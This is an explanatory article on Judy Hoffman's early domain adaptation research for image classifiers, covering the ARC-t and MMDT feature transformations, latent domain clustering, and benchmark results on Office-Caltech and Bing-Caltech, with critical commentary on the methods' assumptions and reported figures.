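# Judy Hoffman's early work on domain adaptation, 2012 to 2014: shared transformations, latent domains and evolving domains

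## Why image classifiers failed outside their training data

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that deals with differences between the data a system is trained on and the data it is used on. In computer vision, the system is typically an image classifier, a program that learns from pictures labelled by people to assign new pictures to categories such as "backpack" or "keyboard". If the training pictures come from an online shop and the classifier is then used on pictures from a cheap camera in an office, its accuracy can fall by half or more. Domain adaptation methods adjust the classifier, or the numbers that represent each picture, to recover some of that accuracy without a whole new set of labels.

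Judy Hoffman worked on this problem as a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and was first author of four papers about it between 2012 and 2014. *Discovering Latent Domains for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (2012), written with Brian Kulis, Kate Saenko and her doctoral adviser, Trevor Darrell, dealt with training sets that mix several kinds of image without labels to tell the kinds apart. *Efficient Learning of Domain-invariant Image Representations*, written with Erik Rodner, Jeff Donahue, Saenko and Darrell and presented in May 2013, described Max-Margin Domain Transforms (MMDT), a method that trains a classifier together with a correction for the change in conditions.

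In the 2014 journal article *Asymmetric and Category Invariant Feature Transformations for Domain Adaptation*, Hoffman, Rodner, Donahue, Kulis and Saenko put MMDT and two older methods into one framework. In *Continuous Manifold Based Adaptation for Evolving Visual Domains*, also from 2014, Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko addressed conditions that keep changing while the classifier is in use.

This line of research predates Hoffman's work. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010), in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains*, built the image collection that most of the later experiments use and proposed a first method. In 2011, Kulis, Saenko and Darrell introduced a more flexible method, the Asymmetric Regularized Cross-domain Transform (ARC-t), in *What You Saw is Not What You Get*. The 2014 journal article names the 2011 paper as the origin of ARC-t, but also lists ARC-t under "our methods",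 which makes it easy to credit the method to Hoffman by mistake. The 2013 paper compares MMDT against ARC-t as a competing method.

### How a classifier of the time worked

Most of these experiments classify images in two separate stages. A fixed procedure turns the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a classifier then learns to assign a category to that list. Adaptation changes the classifier or adds a step between the two stages. The features are called fixed because adaptation doesn't change how they are computed from the image.

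Saenko and colleagues describe the usual procedure. They scale every image to the same width and convert it to grey. A detector called SURF finds points that stand out from their surroundings, and the patch around each point becomes a list of 64 numbers. The researchers group patches from a random subset of the Amazon product pictures into 800 clusters and treat the centre of each cluster as a "visual word". Every patch in a new image then counts as an instance of the word nearest to it. The final feature list is a histogram of how often each of the 800 words occurs, with no record of colour or position.

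In a photo of a backpack against a white background, nearly all the patches lie on the backpack. If the same backpack is on a cluttered desk, the histogram also counts patches from the desk, the cables and the wall. The vocabulary of 800 visual words also comes from clean product pictures, so the procedure has to assign each noisy webcam patch to a word that may describe it poorly.

For the second stage, the papers mostly use a linear support vector machine (SVM). Write *x* for the feature list of an image. For each category *k* the SVM learns a list of weights θₖ and an offset bₖ, and gives the image the score

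θₖ · x + bₖ.

The image goes to the category with the highest score. Geometrically, the points where the score equals zero form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, with images of category *k* on one side and everything else on the other. Training chooses θₖ and bₖ to minimise

½‖θₖ‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢₖ(θₖ · xᵢ + bₖ)),

where yᵢₖ is +1 if training image *i* belongs to category *k* and −1 if it does not. The sum penalises every training image that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which makes the empty margin around the boundary wide. The constant C sets the trade-off between the two.

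A simpler alternative is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the labelled training images, finds the one whose features are closest to the new image's, and copies its category. Saenko et al. and Kulis et al. both tested their methods with this classifier.

Both classifiers assume that new backpacks will have features much like those of the old ones. Until about 2010, object recognition researchers had little chance to notice when this was false because, as Kulis and colleagues point out, they nearly always tested a method on the same dataset they had trained it on.

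### Domains, labels and covariate shift

In this literature, a domain is a set of images produced under similar conditions and treated as samples from a single probability distribution. Domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the training images and that of the images the classifier is used on. The source domain has plentiful labelled training images, and the target domain is where the classifier has to work.

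How many labels the target domain has makes a large practical difference. In supervised adaptation the researcher has a few labelled target images, often three per category, and sometimes none at all for certain categories. In unsupervised adaptation there are target images but no labels. Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko argue for the unsupervised version on the ground that target labels are often expensive or impossible to get. Their paper is the only one of the four that works entirely without them. (The terms vary. Hoffman, Rodner and colleagues' project page, *Domain Adaptation Project*, describes experiments with three labelled images per target category as "semi-supervised", while the 2013 paper calls the same set-up supervised.)

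The papers also use the term "covariate shift", which has a narrower meaning in statistics. There it means that p(x), the distribution of the inputs, differs between source and target, while p(y | x), the probability of each category given the input, is the same in both. In 2012 Hoffman and colleagues defined it as a change in the feature distribution from training to test, without requiring p(y | x) to stay the same. The 2013 paper and the 2014 journal article used "domain adaptation" and "covariate shift" as names for the same problem. Rodner, Hoffman and colleagues came closer to the textbook distinction in *Towards Adapting ImageNet to Reality* (2013), where they assigned changes in p(x) to domain adaptation and changes in p(y | x) to the neighbouring field of transfer learning.

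It seems better to read "covariate shift" in these papers as "the features changed", without assuming that the relationship between features and categories stayed the same. Under strict covariate shift, a given 800-number histogram indicates the same category in both domains, so the best possible rule for the source is also the best possible rule for the target. A real classifier could still fail because it had too few source images in the region where the target images fall, or because a flat boundary is too crude to fit both regions. But ARC-t and MMDT map target features to new positions before classifying them, which makes most sense when the same histogram indicates different categories in the two domains. Strict covariate shift rules this out. Kulis and colleagues illustrate their method with a drawing of such a case, where rotating only one domain's points brings the categories into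 line.

### The test images

Three collections carry most of the experiments. The main one is Office, which Saenko and colleagues released in 2010. It covers 31 categories of object that one might find in an office, from staplers and mugs to desk chairs, in three domains:

- **Amazon** consists of product pictures from the shop's website, about 90 per category, usually with studio lighting and a single standard view.
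- **DSLR** has 423 high-resolution photographs from a digital SLR camera, taken in real rooms with natural light. There are five physical objects per category, with about three pictures of each.
- **Webcam** has 795 pictures of those same objects from a simple webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels, with visible noise and poor colour balance.

DSLR and Webcam show the same objects, so the shift between them comes mostly from the camera. Going from Amazon to either one changes nearly everything about the images.

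The second collection, Office-Caltech, adds a fourth domain from Caltech256, an older benchmark with 256 object categories. Experiments on this collection use only the ten categories that Office and Caltech256 share. The four domains form twelve ordered pairs of source and target, and a method's score is often its average over all twelve.

Bing-Caltech is larger and messier. Alessandro Bergamo and Lorenzo Torresani built it in 2010 by typing the Caltech256 category names into the Bing image search engine, and it has about 300 web images per category. The Bing images are the source domain and Caltech256 is the target. The features are "classemes", 2,625 outputs of classifiers for other visual concepts, instead of SURF histograms. Nobody checked the search results by hand, so some labels are wrong. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2012 experiments but treat the labels as correct.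 They also suspected that web search results contain several hidden domains, such as line drawings and close-up photos, which their method for finding unlabelled domains tries to identify.

### How large the failure was

In the 2013 paper, Hoffman and colleagues compared two SVMs on webcam images from the ten shared categories. They trained one on 200 labelled Amazon images, 20 per category, and the other on 30 labelled webcam images, 3 per category. Averaged over 20 random splits of the data, the webcam-trained SVM got 62.4% right and the Amazon-trained one 33.9%, despite the webcam-trained SVM having far fewer training images. Guessing would give 10%.

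Some of that gap may come from testing on objects that were also in the training set. Webcam has only five physical objects per category, with about five pictures of each. Kulis and colleagues kept pictures of the test objects out of the training set, whereas the 2013 paper describes its splits only as random. If a mug appears in both halves of a split, the webcam-trained SVM can classify its test pictures correctly by recognising that particular mug. This is unlikely to account for the whole 28 points, but 62.4% probably overstates how well an SVM can learn a category from three images.

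In results from 2010, Saenko and colleagues held the training domain fixed and changed the test images. For one extreme shift, an SVM got 54% right on held-out images from its own domain and 20% on the new one, over all 31 categories. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on Amazon images did worse, getting 33% right on other Amazon images and 3% on webcam images, which is about what guessing gives with 31 categories.

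How much accuracy a classifier loses depends heavily on the pair of domains. In the 2013 paper, an SVM trained on Webcam images scored 66.6% on DSLR images, compared with 55.1% for one trained on DSLR images. The two domains contain the same objects, and the Webcam training set had eight labelled images per category, compared with three for DSLR. It would be a mistake to discard the source data when the shift is this mild.

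Hand-made features do not explain the whole problem. Deep neural networks, which learn their features from data, were replacing SURF histograms by the time Hoffman finished her doctorate. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) cites reports that training a deep network on a large dataset reduces dataset bias but does not remove it.

### Bias, degradation, reliability

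The four papers describe the problem in terms of bias and lost accuracy. The 2012 paper opens with "dataset bias", a term taken from a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros. People collect images in particular ways, and a classifier learns the resulting patterns along with the categories. In the 2014 article, Hoffman and colleagues likewise attribute most domain shift to "data collection bias". They list factors that can differ, such as pose, viewing angle, resolution, motion blur, lighting, background clutter and the camera itself, and add that one often does not know which of them has changed. Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko write that classifiers trained on one distribution "often fail when faced with a different distribution at ...".

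The researchers had practical uses in mind. A caption in the 2014 article describes the webcam pictures as coming from a robot-mounted camera, and Saenko and colleagues had chosen the webcam partly because many robots carried similar sensors. The paper on evolving domains uses images from a traffic camera and mentions spam filters, whose task changes because spammers alter their tactics. However, no robot acts on a classification in any of the experiments, and the researchers don't estimate the consequences of a mistake.

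None of the four papers is framed as work on AI safety. Describing their subject as reliability is an interpretation, and the best support for it in the papers is the problem they address, in which a system works where its developers tested it but fails, unchanged, where people use it. Rodner and colleagues called domain shift "one of the major barriers for the application of classifiers in real-world systems".

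Hoffman's later descriptions of her work also emphasize safety and reliability. In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Learning Algorithms for Transferable Visual Recognition*, she writes of autonomous vehicles and household robots that need visual information to do their tasks "safely and correctly". Her examples of failure are a pedestrian detector trained in Palo Alto that gets worse in Rome, and one trained in sunshine that fails in snow. In a 2021 interview with the conference newsletter CVPR Daily, she said that she tries to make visual recognition systems "robust and reliable", and named domain adaptation as part of that effort. Her current home page, *Dr. Judy Hoffman*, lists robustness and fairness next to domain adaptation among her interests, and gives her aim as AI systems that "can reliably benefit" people. Georgia Tech's *Judy Hoffman* page reports a later US government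 grant for a related proposal, *Vision Systems for an Evolving World*, with self-driving cars as the main example. These sources are all later than the four papers, so they are better evidence for how Hoffman came to see the work than for what she and her co-authors set out to show in 2012.

This interpretation fits the papers' measurements less well, because their main results are averages. Most experiments are scored by accuracy, the share of test images assigned the right category. The traffic camera experiment is scored by average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking the true positives above the rest. The ± figures show how much the average varies between random splits. A classifier can average 60% with near-perfect results on most categories and total failure on a few, and those few could be what matters for something like a pedestrian detector.

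Hoffman and colleagues prove that MMDT's training procedure converges by showing that no step can increase the quantity it minimises. They give no upper limit on the error rate in the target domain.

The papers also leave open whether a classifier's output can reveal that an image is unlike its training data. An SVM's score is little help, because it grows with distance from the decision boundary, and an image unlike anything in the training set can lie very far from that boundary. Hoffman, Darrell and Saenko show some traffic-camera images that the unadapted classifier got wrong with high confidence, taken in conditions missing from its training images, such as night, snow and fog. They chose these images to show which errors their method corrects, and did not test whether those errors could be detected without labels.

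## One transformation shared by all object categories

ARC-t and MMDT both correct for domain shift by multiplying the features of every target image by the same matrix, W, whatever the object's category, before comparing them with source images. If a webcam blurs the texture of a backpack, it presumably does much the same to a stapler, so researchers can learn W from categories that have labelled target images and apply it to categories that have none. Methods that adjust each category's classifier separately can't do this, because they need labelled target images for every category.

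In the 2014 journal article, Hoffman and colleagues write these methods as one optimisation problem. They look for the W that minimises

r(W) + λ L(W, X, Z, y, h),

where X and Z are the labelled source and target features, and y and h are their labels. The loss L measures how badly W fits the labelled images. The penalty r keeps W simple, which matters when there are only a few dozen target images to learn from, and λ sets the balance between the two.

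### Matching pairs of images

ARC-t and the symmetric method that Saenko and colleagues proposed in 2010 use the same loss. For a source image x and a target image z, the similarity is xᵀWz, the dot product of x with the transformed z. It should be above some constant u if the two images belong to the same category, and below another constant l if they don't. Each pair that breaks its constraint adds the square of

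max(0, u − xᵀWz) for the same category, or
max(0, xᵀWz − l) for different categories.

The journal prints both expressions with their signs reversed, which would penalise pairs for satisfying the constraints. The same error is in Hoffman and colleagues' manuscript, so it was not introduced in printing.

The two methods differ in their penalties. The symmetric method uses the LogDet penalty, r(W) = tr(W) − log det(W), which is defined only for symmetric positive definite matrices. Any such matrix factors as W = RᵀR, so the similarity becomes (Rx)·(Rz), and the method applies the same map R to both domains. The penalty is smallest when W is the identity matrix, which makes the similarity an ordinary dot product.

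ARC-t penalizes W by half its squared Frobenius norm, ½‖W‖², which is half the sum of the squared entries of W. This penalty works for any matrix, so ARC-t can rotate one domain without changing the other. W can also be rectangular, for instance to map 600 target features to 800 source features. Without data, W would be zero under this penalty.

Hoffman and colleagues also prove that ARC-t needs only the dot products between images of the same domain. The matrix to be learned then has one row per labelled source image and one column per labelled target image. With 200 source and 30 target images, it has 6,000 entries, compared with 640,000 for a W that acts directly on 800 features. Replacing the dot products with a non-linear kernel function gives a non-linear map between the domains.

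### A shift that no symmetric matrix can undo

Suppose each image has two features, and the target domain is the source domain rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise. Categories A and B have labelled target images, but category C has none.

| Category | Source | Target | Target after W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) |

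The similarity xᵀWz between source A and target A is w₁₂, the top right entry of W. Between source B and target B it is −w₂₁, the negative of the bottom left entry. These two entries are equal in a symmetric matrix, so if one similarity is positive, the other must be negative, and no symmetric W can match both categories.

The matrix W = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], which turns the target back by 90 degrees, makes both similarities equal to 1. If u = 1, l = 0 and equality satisfies a constraint, W is the smallest matrix that satisfies every constraint from the labelled images, so ARC-t's penalty favours it. W also puts target C in the right place, although it was learned without any target images of C.

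The point (−1, 0) is C in the source and B in the target, so this isn't covariate shift in the strict sense. A classifier that was perfect on the source would label every target B as C.

W places the target images of C correctly only because they moved in the same way as those of A and B. If they had turned by 45 degrees instead, W would have put them at about (−0.7, 0.7), halfway between B and C. This error would not have shown up in the labelled images, because W would still have fitted all of them perfectly.

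### Learning the classifier and the transformation together

ARC-t optimises for high similarity between every pair of same-category images, and a separate classifier then uses the result. But correct classification only requires each target image to be on the right side of the classifier's decision boundaries. MMDT optimises for that directly by learning the transformation W and the SVM's hyperplanes from a single objective.

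Append a constant 1 to every feature list. This absorbs the SVM's offsets into its weights θₖ, and lets W shift points as well as rotate and stretch them. MMDT then minimises

J(W, θ) = ½‖W‖² + ½ Σₖ ‖θₖ‖²
 + C_S Σₖ Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢₖ θₖ·xᵢ)
 + C_T Σₖ Σⱼ max(0, 1 − hⱼₖ θₖ·Wzⱼ).

The second line is the usual SVM loss on the source images. The third is the same loss on the target images after W has moved them into the source domain. The labels hⱼₖ are +1 or −1 for target images, just as yᵢₖ are for source images.

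W and θ multiply each other in the last line, so the problem as a whole is not convex. With either one fixed, though, it is convex in the other, and the algorithm alternates:

1. Train the SVM on the source images alone.
2. Hold the hyperplanes fixed and find the best W.
3. Hold W fixed and retrain the SVM on the source images and the transformed target images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until J stops falling.

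Neither step can increase J, and J can't go below zero, so J must converge. In the 2013 paper, Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is "guaranteed to converge to a local optimum". In the journal article, they claim only that the objective converges, which is all this argument proves.

Alternating between W and θ can stop at a point that is not a minimum. Suppose the only data is one target point, z = 1, with label +1. Then W and θ are single numbers and J = ½W² + ½θ² + C max(0, 1 − Wθ). At W = θ = 0, changing either number alone increases J, so the alternation stops there with J = C. But if C is above 1, increasing both by the same small amount lowers J, and W = θ = 1 gives J = 1. MMDT's source images normally keep θ away from zero, so it should avoid stopping at this point, but it still isn't guaranteed to find the best W.

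MMDT also has far fewer constraints than ARC-t. ARC-t needs one for every pair of a source and a target image, so 200 source and 30 target images give 6,000. When MMDT solves for W, it needs one for every pair of a category and a target image, so ten categories and the same 30 target images give 300. Doubling the number of source images would double ARC-t's total and leave MMDT's unchanged.

### Why W has low rank

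Later in 2013, Rodner and colleagues found a property of W that let them use MMDT on much larger datasets. With the hyperplanes fixed, the score θₖ·Wzⱼ is a weighted sum of the entries of W, and the weights are the entries of the matrix θₖzⱼᵀ. Finding W is therefore another SVM problem, with each of these matrices as a training example. An SVM's solution is always a weighted sum of its training examples, so

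W = Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ θₖzⱼᵀ = Σₖ θₖβₖᵀ, where βₖ = Σⱼ aₖⱼzⱼ.

Each term θₖβₖᵀ has rank one, so the rank of W is at most the number of categories. With ten categories and 800 features, the algorithm can store ten lists βₖ, or 8,000 numbers, instead of the 640,000 entries of W. The computation per update then grows with the number of target features instead of the product of the source and target feature counts.

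The low-rank W maps any direction absent from the labelled target images to zero, and with ten categories it keeps at most ten of the 800 dimensions. Rodner and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too restrictive when there are few categories, so they penalise ‖W − I‖² instead of ‖W‖², which gives W = I + Σₖ θₖβₖᵀ. This matrix can have full rank, and it leaves any direction absent from the labelled target images unchanged.

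They tested the faster algorithm on 84 categories, with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, as the source and objects cropped from everyday scenes in the SUN2012 database as the target. For 11 categories they withheld all target labels and learned W from the rest. The transferred classifiers beat SVMs trained on up to 100 labelled target images. This reduced the need for target labels, but accuracy on these categories was below 30% for every method.

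### Results on the twelve shifts

The main comparison in the journal article uses Office-Caltech, with three labelled target images per category. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the best result for each shift in bold. The "source" and "target" columns give results for SVMs trained only on labelled images from that domain. GFK, the geodesic flow kernel, compares images through a continuous series of spaces between the two domains.

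| Shift | Source | Target | GFK | Symmetric | ARC-t | MMDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon → Webcam | 33.9 | 62.4 | 58.6 | 51.0 | 55.7 | **64.6** |
| Amazon → DSLR | 35.0 | 55.9 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 50.2 | **56.7** |
| Webcam → Amazon | 35.7 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 43.7 | 43.4 | **47.7** |
| Webcam → DSLR | 66.6 | 55.1 | 70.5 | 69.8 | **71.3** | 67.0 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 34.0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 42.7 | 42.5 | **46.9** |
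| DSLR → Webcam | 74.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | **78.4** | 78.3 | 74.1 |
| Amazon → Caltech | 35.1 | 32.0 | 36.0 | **39.1** | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Webcam → Caltech | 31.3 | 30.4 | 31.1 | **34.0** | 31.9 | 32.2 |
| DSLR → Caltech | 31.4 | 31.7 | 32.9 | **34.9** | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Caltech → Amazon | 35.9 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 43.8 | 44.1 | **49.4** |
| Caltech → Webcam | 30.8 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 50.5 | 55.9 | **63.8** |
| Caltech → DSLR | 35.6 | 55.8 | **57.7** | 48.6 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
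| Mean | 40.0 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 49.5 | **52.5** |

MMDT has the best average, but its lead is small. The GFK figures come from Hoffman and colleagues' own implementation. GFK's developers reported 51.65%, which would cut the lead to less than a point.

The text of the 2013 paper reports that its method has the highest accuracy on 9 of the 12 shifts, but the table in the final version shows 8. The journal article reports 6 because it adds the symmetric method to the comparison, and that method has the highest accuracy on two of the 8.

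On the shift from Amazon to Webcam, most of the improvement over the source SVM comes from having a few labelled target images. MMDT scores 30.7 points higher than the source SVM, but the target SVM, trained on only the 30 labelled webcam images, scores 28.5 points higher without any adaptation. ARC-t scores almost seven points lower than the target SVM, even though it uses the same 30 images and 200 more from Amazon.

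MMDT did best when one domain was very different from the other and the target labels were informative. Between Webcam and DSLR, which show the same physical objects, it barely improved on the source SVM in one direction and did slightly worse in the other. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that constraints on individual pairs of images are more meaningful when the shift is small. The penalty on W may also contribute, because it pulls W towards zero even when almost no correction is needed and W should be close to the identity.

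The shared W is asymmetric, so it can map between feature spaces of different sizes. One experiment tested this with DSLR as the target, using a vocabulary of 600 visual words for the target features and 800 for the source features. An SVM trained on the source could not be applied to the target features. Over all 31 Office categories, MMDT reached 62.3% accuracy with Amazon as the source and 63.3% with Webcam. ARC-t reached 58.2% in both cases, and an SVM trained on the target reached 52 to 53%. The test was fairly easy because both feature sets are counts of the same kind of image patch.

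In the other experiment, only the first 15 Office categories had labelled DSLR images, and the test used the remaining categories. With Amazon as the source, MMDT got 44.6%, ARC-t 41.4%, GFK 38.9% and the unadapted SVM 10.3%, so a correction learned from some objects carried over to others. With Webcam as the source, the order of the three adapted methods reversed. GFK got 62.9%, ARC-t 59.4% and MMDT 58.3%, all still above the unadapted SVM's 51.6%.

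### From fixed to learned features

The journal article ends by reporting preliminary experiments in which domain shift persisted with features from deep convolutional networks. Hoffman, Tzeng and colleagues (2013) had measured this shift directly in *One-Shot Adaptation of Supervised Deep Convolutional Models*. They froze a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images and used its upper layers as features for 16 Office categories. An SVM trained on Amazon images correctly classified 80.2% of other Amazon images and 54.1% of webcam images.

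With one labelled webcam image per category, MMDT raised accuracy from 54.1% to 68.1%. An SVM trained on those 16 webcam images alone got 65.0%. A method by Hal Daumé III, much simpler than MMDT, got 72.1%. It gives each image three copies of its features, one shared by both domains and one for each domain, replaces the copy for the other domain with zeros, and trains an ordinary SVM on the result. MMDT's advantage is that it can also handle categories without target labels, which Daumé's method has no way to adapt.

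In *Deep Domain Confusion* (2014), Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues took the next step of training the features and the adaptation together. They added a layer of 256 numbers to a pretrained network and trained it to reduce both the classification error on labelled images and the distance between the average source features and the average target features. Measuring that distance requires no labels. On the shift from Amazon to Webcam, over all 31 categories, accuracy reached 84.1% with three labelled target images per category and 59.4% with none. The best earlier results they list, from fixed deep features, were 80.7% and 52.2%. Learning the features improved accuracy more when there were no target labels, although the remaining error was also higher in that setting.

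Fixed features are in use again because many people now work with large pretrained models that they can't or don't want to retrain. The usual linear correction is CORAL (correlation alignment), which matches the covariances of the source and target features. Unlike ARC-t and MMDT, it uses no target labels, so it can miss some shifts. If the target in the earlier example had turned by 180 degrees, A and C would have swapped places, but the covariances would already match and CORAL would change nothing.

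*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 such methods on features from pretrained networks, choosing each method's settings without target labels. On Office, a classifier trained on the source got 65% accuracy, the best linear alignment 66%, and a classifier trained on labelled target images 89%. On the larger Office-Home benchmark, the figures were 56%, 57% and 80%. Simple linear methods still had some of the best average ranks across images, text and other data, mainly because they rarely reduced accuracy by much.

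Some recent results are more encouraging. In *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, You, Lu and Huang (2025) replace the missing source data with the test images that the model classifies most confidently, and align the features of the other test images with theirs. The model itself is unchanged, and they report an improvement of 1.86% over existing methods on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. However, their error bound gets worse as more of the confident predictions are wrong, and confident errors are a known problem under domain shift. *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) also returns to the older geometric methods, using the model's text features as a fixed reference for its image features.

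*COSMO* (2026), a method built on CLIP that needs no source data during adaptation, reaches 93.0% on the full set of 31 Office categories, and the paper calls the benchmark saturated. On harder shifts, linear alignment can reduce accuracy. *BhopalMLS* (2026) applied CORAL to laser scans of city streets, using features from two frozen 3D models. CORAL matched the covariances almost exactly, but a classifier labelled the parts of each scene 3.0 to 5.9 points less accurately than the same classifier retrained without CORAL.

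## Finding domains that nobody has labelled

ARC-t and MMDT learn a single W, which makes sense if all the source images come from one domain. But the web images in Bing-Caltech mix photos with line drawings, and nothing marks which is which. The line drawings are a latent domain, a domain that is present in the data but not labelled.

A domain such as line drawings can include people, bicycles, mugs and other categories. It also differs from a dataset, which is whatever somebody collected and released together. Gong, Grauman and Sha (2013), in *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation*, call it a "troubling practice" to treat the two as the same. If a set of action videos mixes views from 30 and 90 degrees, a model trained on all of it must handle differences between people and between camera angles at once.

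Hoffman and colleagues' 2012 paper presents one method for using several source domains when the domain labels are known, and another for finding the domains when they aren't.

### A separate transformation for each source

Suppose one source has low-resolution colour images, another has high-resolution grey ones, and the target images are high-resolution and in colour. W should discard fine detail when comparing a target image with the first source, and colour when comparing it with the second. A single W for both sources has to compromise, and may end up discarding both detail and colour.

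Hoffman and colleagues therefore use ARC-t to learn one transformation Wₛ for each source domain *s*. The probability that a target image z belongs to category *c* is then

p(c | z) = Σₛ p(s | z) p(c | s, z).

The first factor, p(s | z), is the probability that z belongs to domain *s*, estimated by an SVM trained to distinguish the source domains. The second comes from a category classifier for that domain. If the domain probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the two category classifiers give "mug" 0.6 and 0.2, then "mug" gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. In the experiments, each category classifier is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the image in its domain most similar to z under Wₛ and uses that similarity to score the image's category.

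One weakness is that the domain SVM is trained only on source images, while z comes from the target. A sharp colour photo belongs to neither source in the example, so p(s | z) can at best measure which source it resembles more.

### Clustering by domain instead of category

Clustering is the obvious way to group images without domain labels, but the standard method, k-means, tends to group them by category instead of by domain. It chooses a fixed number of centres and assigns each image to the nearest, to keep the total squared distance small. Because researchers designed features like SURF histograms to separate categories, bicycles tend to end up in one cluster and people in another.

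Hoffman and colleagues prevent this by using the category labels, which the source images do have. With K categories and S domains, they form K × S local clusters, each meant to hold one category in one domain, such as bicycle drawings. They then group the local clusters into S domains. If μⱼ is the mean of local cluster *j* and mₛ is the mean of domain *s*, the algorithm minimises

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ₍ᵢ₎‖² + Σⱼ ‖μⱼ − mₛ₍ⱼ₎‖²,

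where j(i) is the local cluster of image *i* and s(j) is the domain of local cluster *j*. There are two constraints, which Hoffman and colleagues labelled "category separated" and "do-not-link" in slides from December 2012:

- All the images in a local cluster have the same category.
- Each domain contains exactly one local cluster from each category.

(The printed formula for the second constraint also sums over categories, which would allow each domain only one local cluster in total. The text gives the intended version.)

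After an initial clustering, the algorithm repeats four updates until the objective stops falling:

1. Assign each image to the nearest local cluster of its own category.
2. Set each μⱼ to the average of its images and its domain's mean, with the domain mean counting as one extra image.
3. Assign the local clusters to the nearest domains that the second constraint allows.
4. Set each mₛ to the average of its local cluster means.

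With few domains, step 3 can try every assignment. The domain means are fixed at that point, so each category can be handled separately, with two possible assignments for two domains and six for three.

Suppose there are four images with two features each: a person drawing at (0, 0), a person photo at (0, 2), a bicycle drawing at (10, 0) and a bicycle photo at (10, 2). There are three ways to divide them into two pairs:

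| Grouping | Pairs | Squared distance to pair means |
|---|---|---|
| By category | both people; both bicycles | 4 |
| By style | both drawings; both photos | 100 |
| Mixed | person drawing and bicycle photo; person photo and bicycle drawing | 104 |

K-means would choose the grouping by category, but the constraints rule it out. Grouping by style then gives a slightly lower value than the mixed grouping. In the full objective, the local means can move towards the domain means, which halves these two values to 50 for style and 52 for the mixed grouping.

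Let **a** be the change in features from the person drawing to the person photo, and **b** the same change for the bicycle. The mixed grouping is worse than the grouping by style by **a** · **b**, which gives the gap of 4 because both changes are (0, 2). If the bicycle drawing and photo swapped places, the dot product would be −4 and the algorithm would prefer the wrong grouping. So finding the domains depends on much the same assumption as sharing W across categories, that a change in conditions moves every category's features in a similar direction.

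The result also depends on the starting point. In the mixed grouping both domain means are at (5, 1), so in step 3 no local cluster is closer to the other domain's mean. No image is closer to the other local cluster of its category either. An algorithm that starts from this grouping and only makes changes that lower the objective will stay there.

### Tests on known and unknown domains

Hoffman and colleagues first tested the mixture of transformations with known domains. They extended Office with a blurred copy of Webcam and a copy of Amazon with every image mirrored and rotated by 10 to 20 degrees. They learned the transformations from the first 15 categories and tested on the rest, for which the classifier had no labelled target images. Nearest neighbour without adaptation averaged 28.9% over eleven combinations of sources and target. Using a single transformation added 3.27 points, and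 using one per source added 5.45.

Tuning is unlikely to explain the difference, because Hoffman and her colleagues set the weight on the constraints to the value that worked best for the single transformation. But in about half the combinations, one of the sources was an altered copy of the target, which makes the test somewhat artificial.

Next they mixed pairs of these five domains, hid the domain labels and checked how well clustering recovered them. Their algorithm clearly beat k-means and a constrained hierarchical method on 7 of the 10 pairs. It could not separate Amazon from its rotated, mirrored copy, because their features were so similar. This failure may not matter much, since the classifier's input is also nearly the same for both.

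The last test used Bing-Caltech, with 15 categories for learning the transformations and another 15 for testing. Accuracy was about 44% with discovered domains and 40% with a single transformation. Hoffman and colleagues write that they lacked the time to choose the constraint weight by cross-validation, so they reported test-set results for a range of weights, and both figures are the best from that range. Discovered domains helped over a wider range of weights than the single transformation, which did worse than no adaptation when the weight was heavy.

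Hoffman and colleagues had to set the number of domains, S, by hand. They used 2 for the accuracy test and 3 for their illustrations, where the clusters look like cartoons, product pictures and cluttered scenes. The illustrations show only the images nearest each domain's mean, so they reveal little about the rest. The second constraint can also force a bad split. If the search returned no bicycle drawings, the algorithm would still have to split the bicycle photos in two and put one half in the same domain as the drawings of people.

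### Rival methods

Gong and colleagues look for domains that are as distinct as possible. They map the features with a non-linear kernel, measure the distance between the averages of each pair of domains, and maximise the total. Every domain must have roughly the same mix of categories as the whole training set, which stops the method from separating the data by category. Adding domains always increases the total distance, so they choose the number of domains with a second criterion, learnability. They train and cross-validate classifiers within each domain, and pick the number that gives the highest average accuracy.

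They compared their domains with Hoffman's on the ten shared categories of Office-Caltech. Except in the pooled row, the table shows accuracy in per cent when adapting from the single domain that works best for each target. Choosing that domain requires target labels, so these figures are optimistic.

| Source domains | Amazon, Caltech → DSLR, Webcam | Caltech, DSLR, Webcam → Amazon |
|---|---|---|
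| All images pooled | 41.7 | 41.0 |
| Original datasets | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Random split | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| K-means | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 39.5 | 34.6 |
| Gong and colleagues | **42.6** | **44.6** |

Hoffman's domains did no better than a random split here. On a third test, from DSLR and Webcam to Amazon and Caltech, they scored 33.7%, compared with 32.6% for the original datasets, 35.5% for Gong's domains and 35.8% for pooling everything. Gong and colleagues adapted with the geodesic flow kernel, so they tested Hoffman's domains without the mixture of ARC-t transformations.

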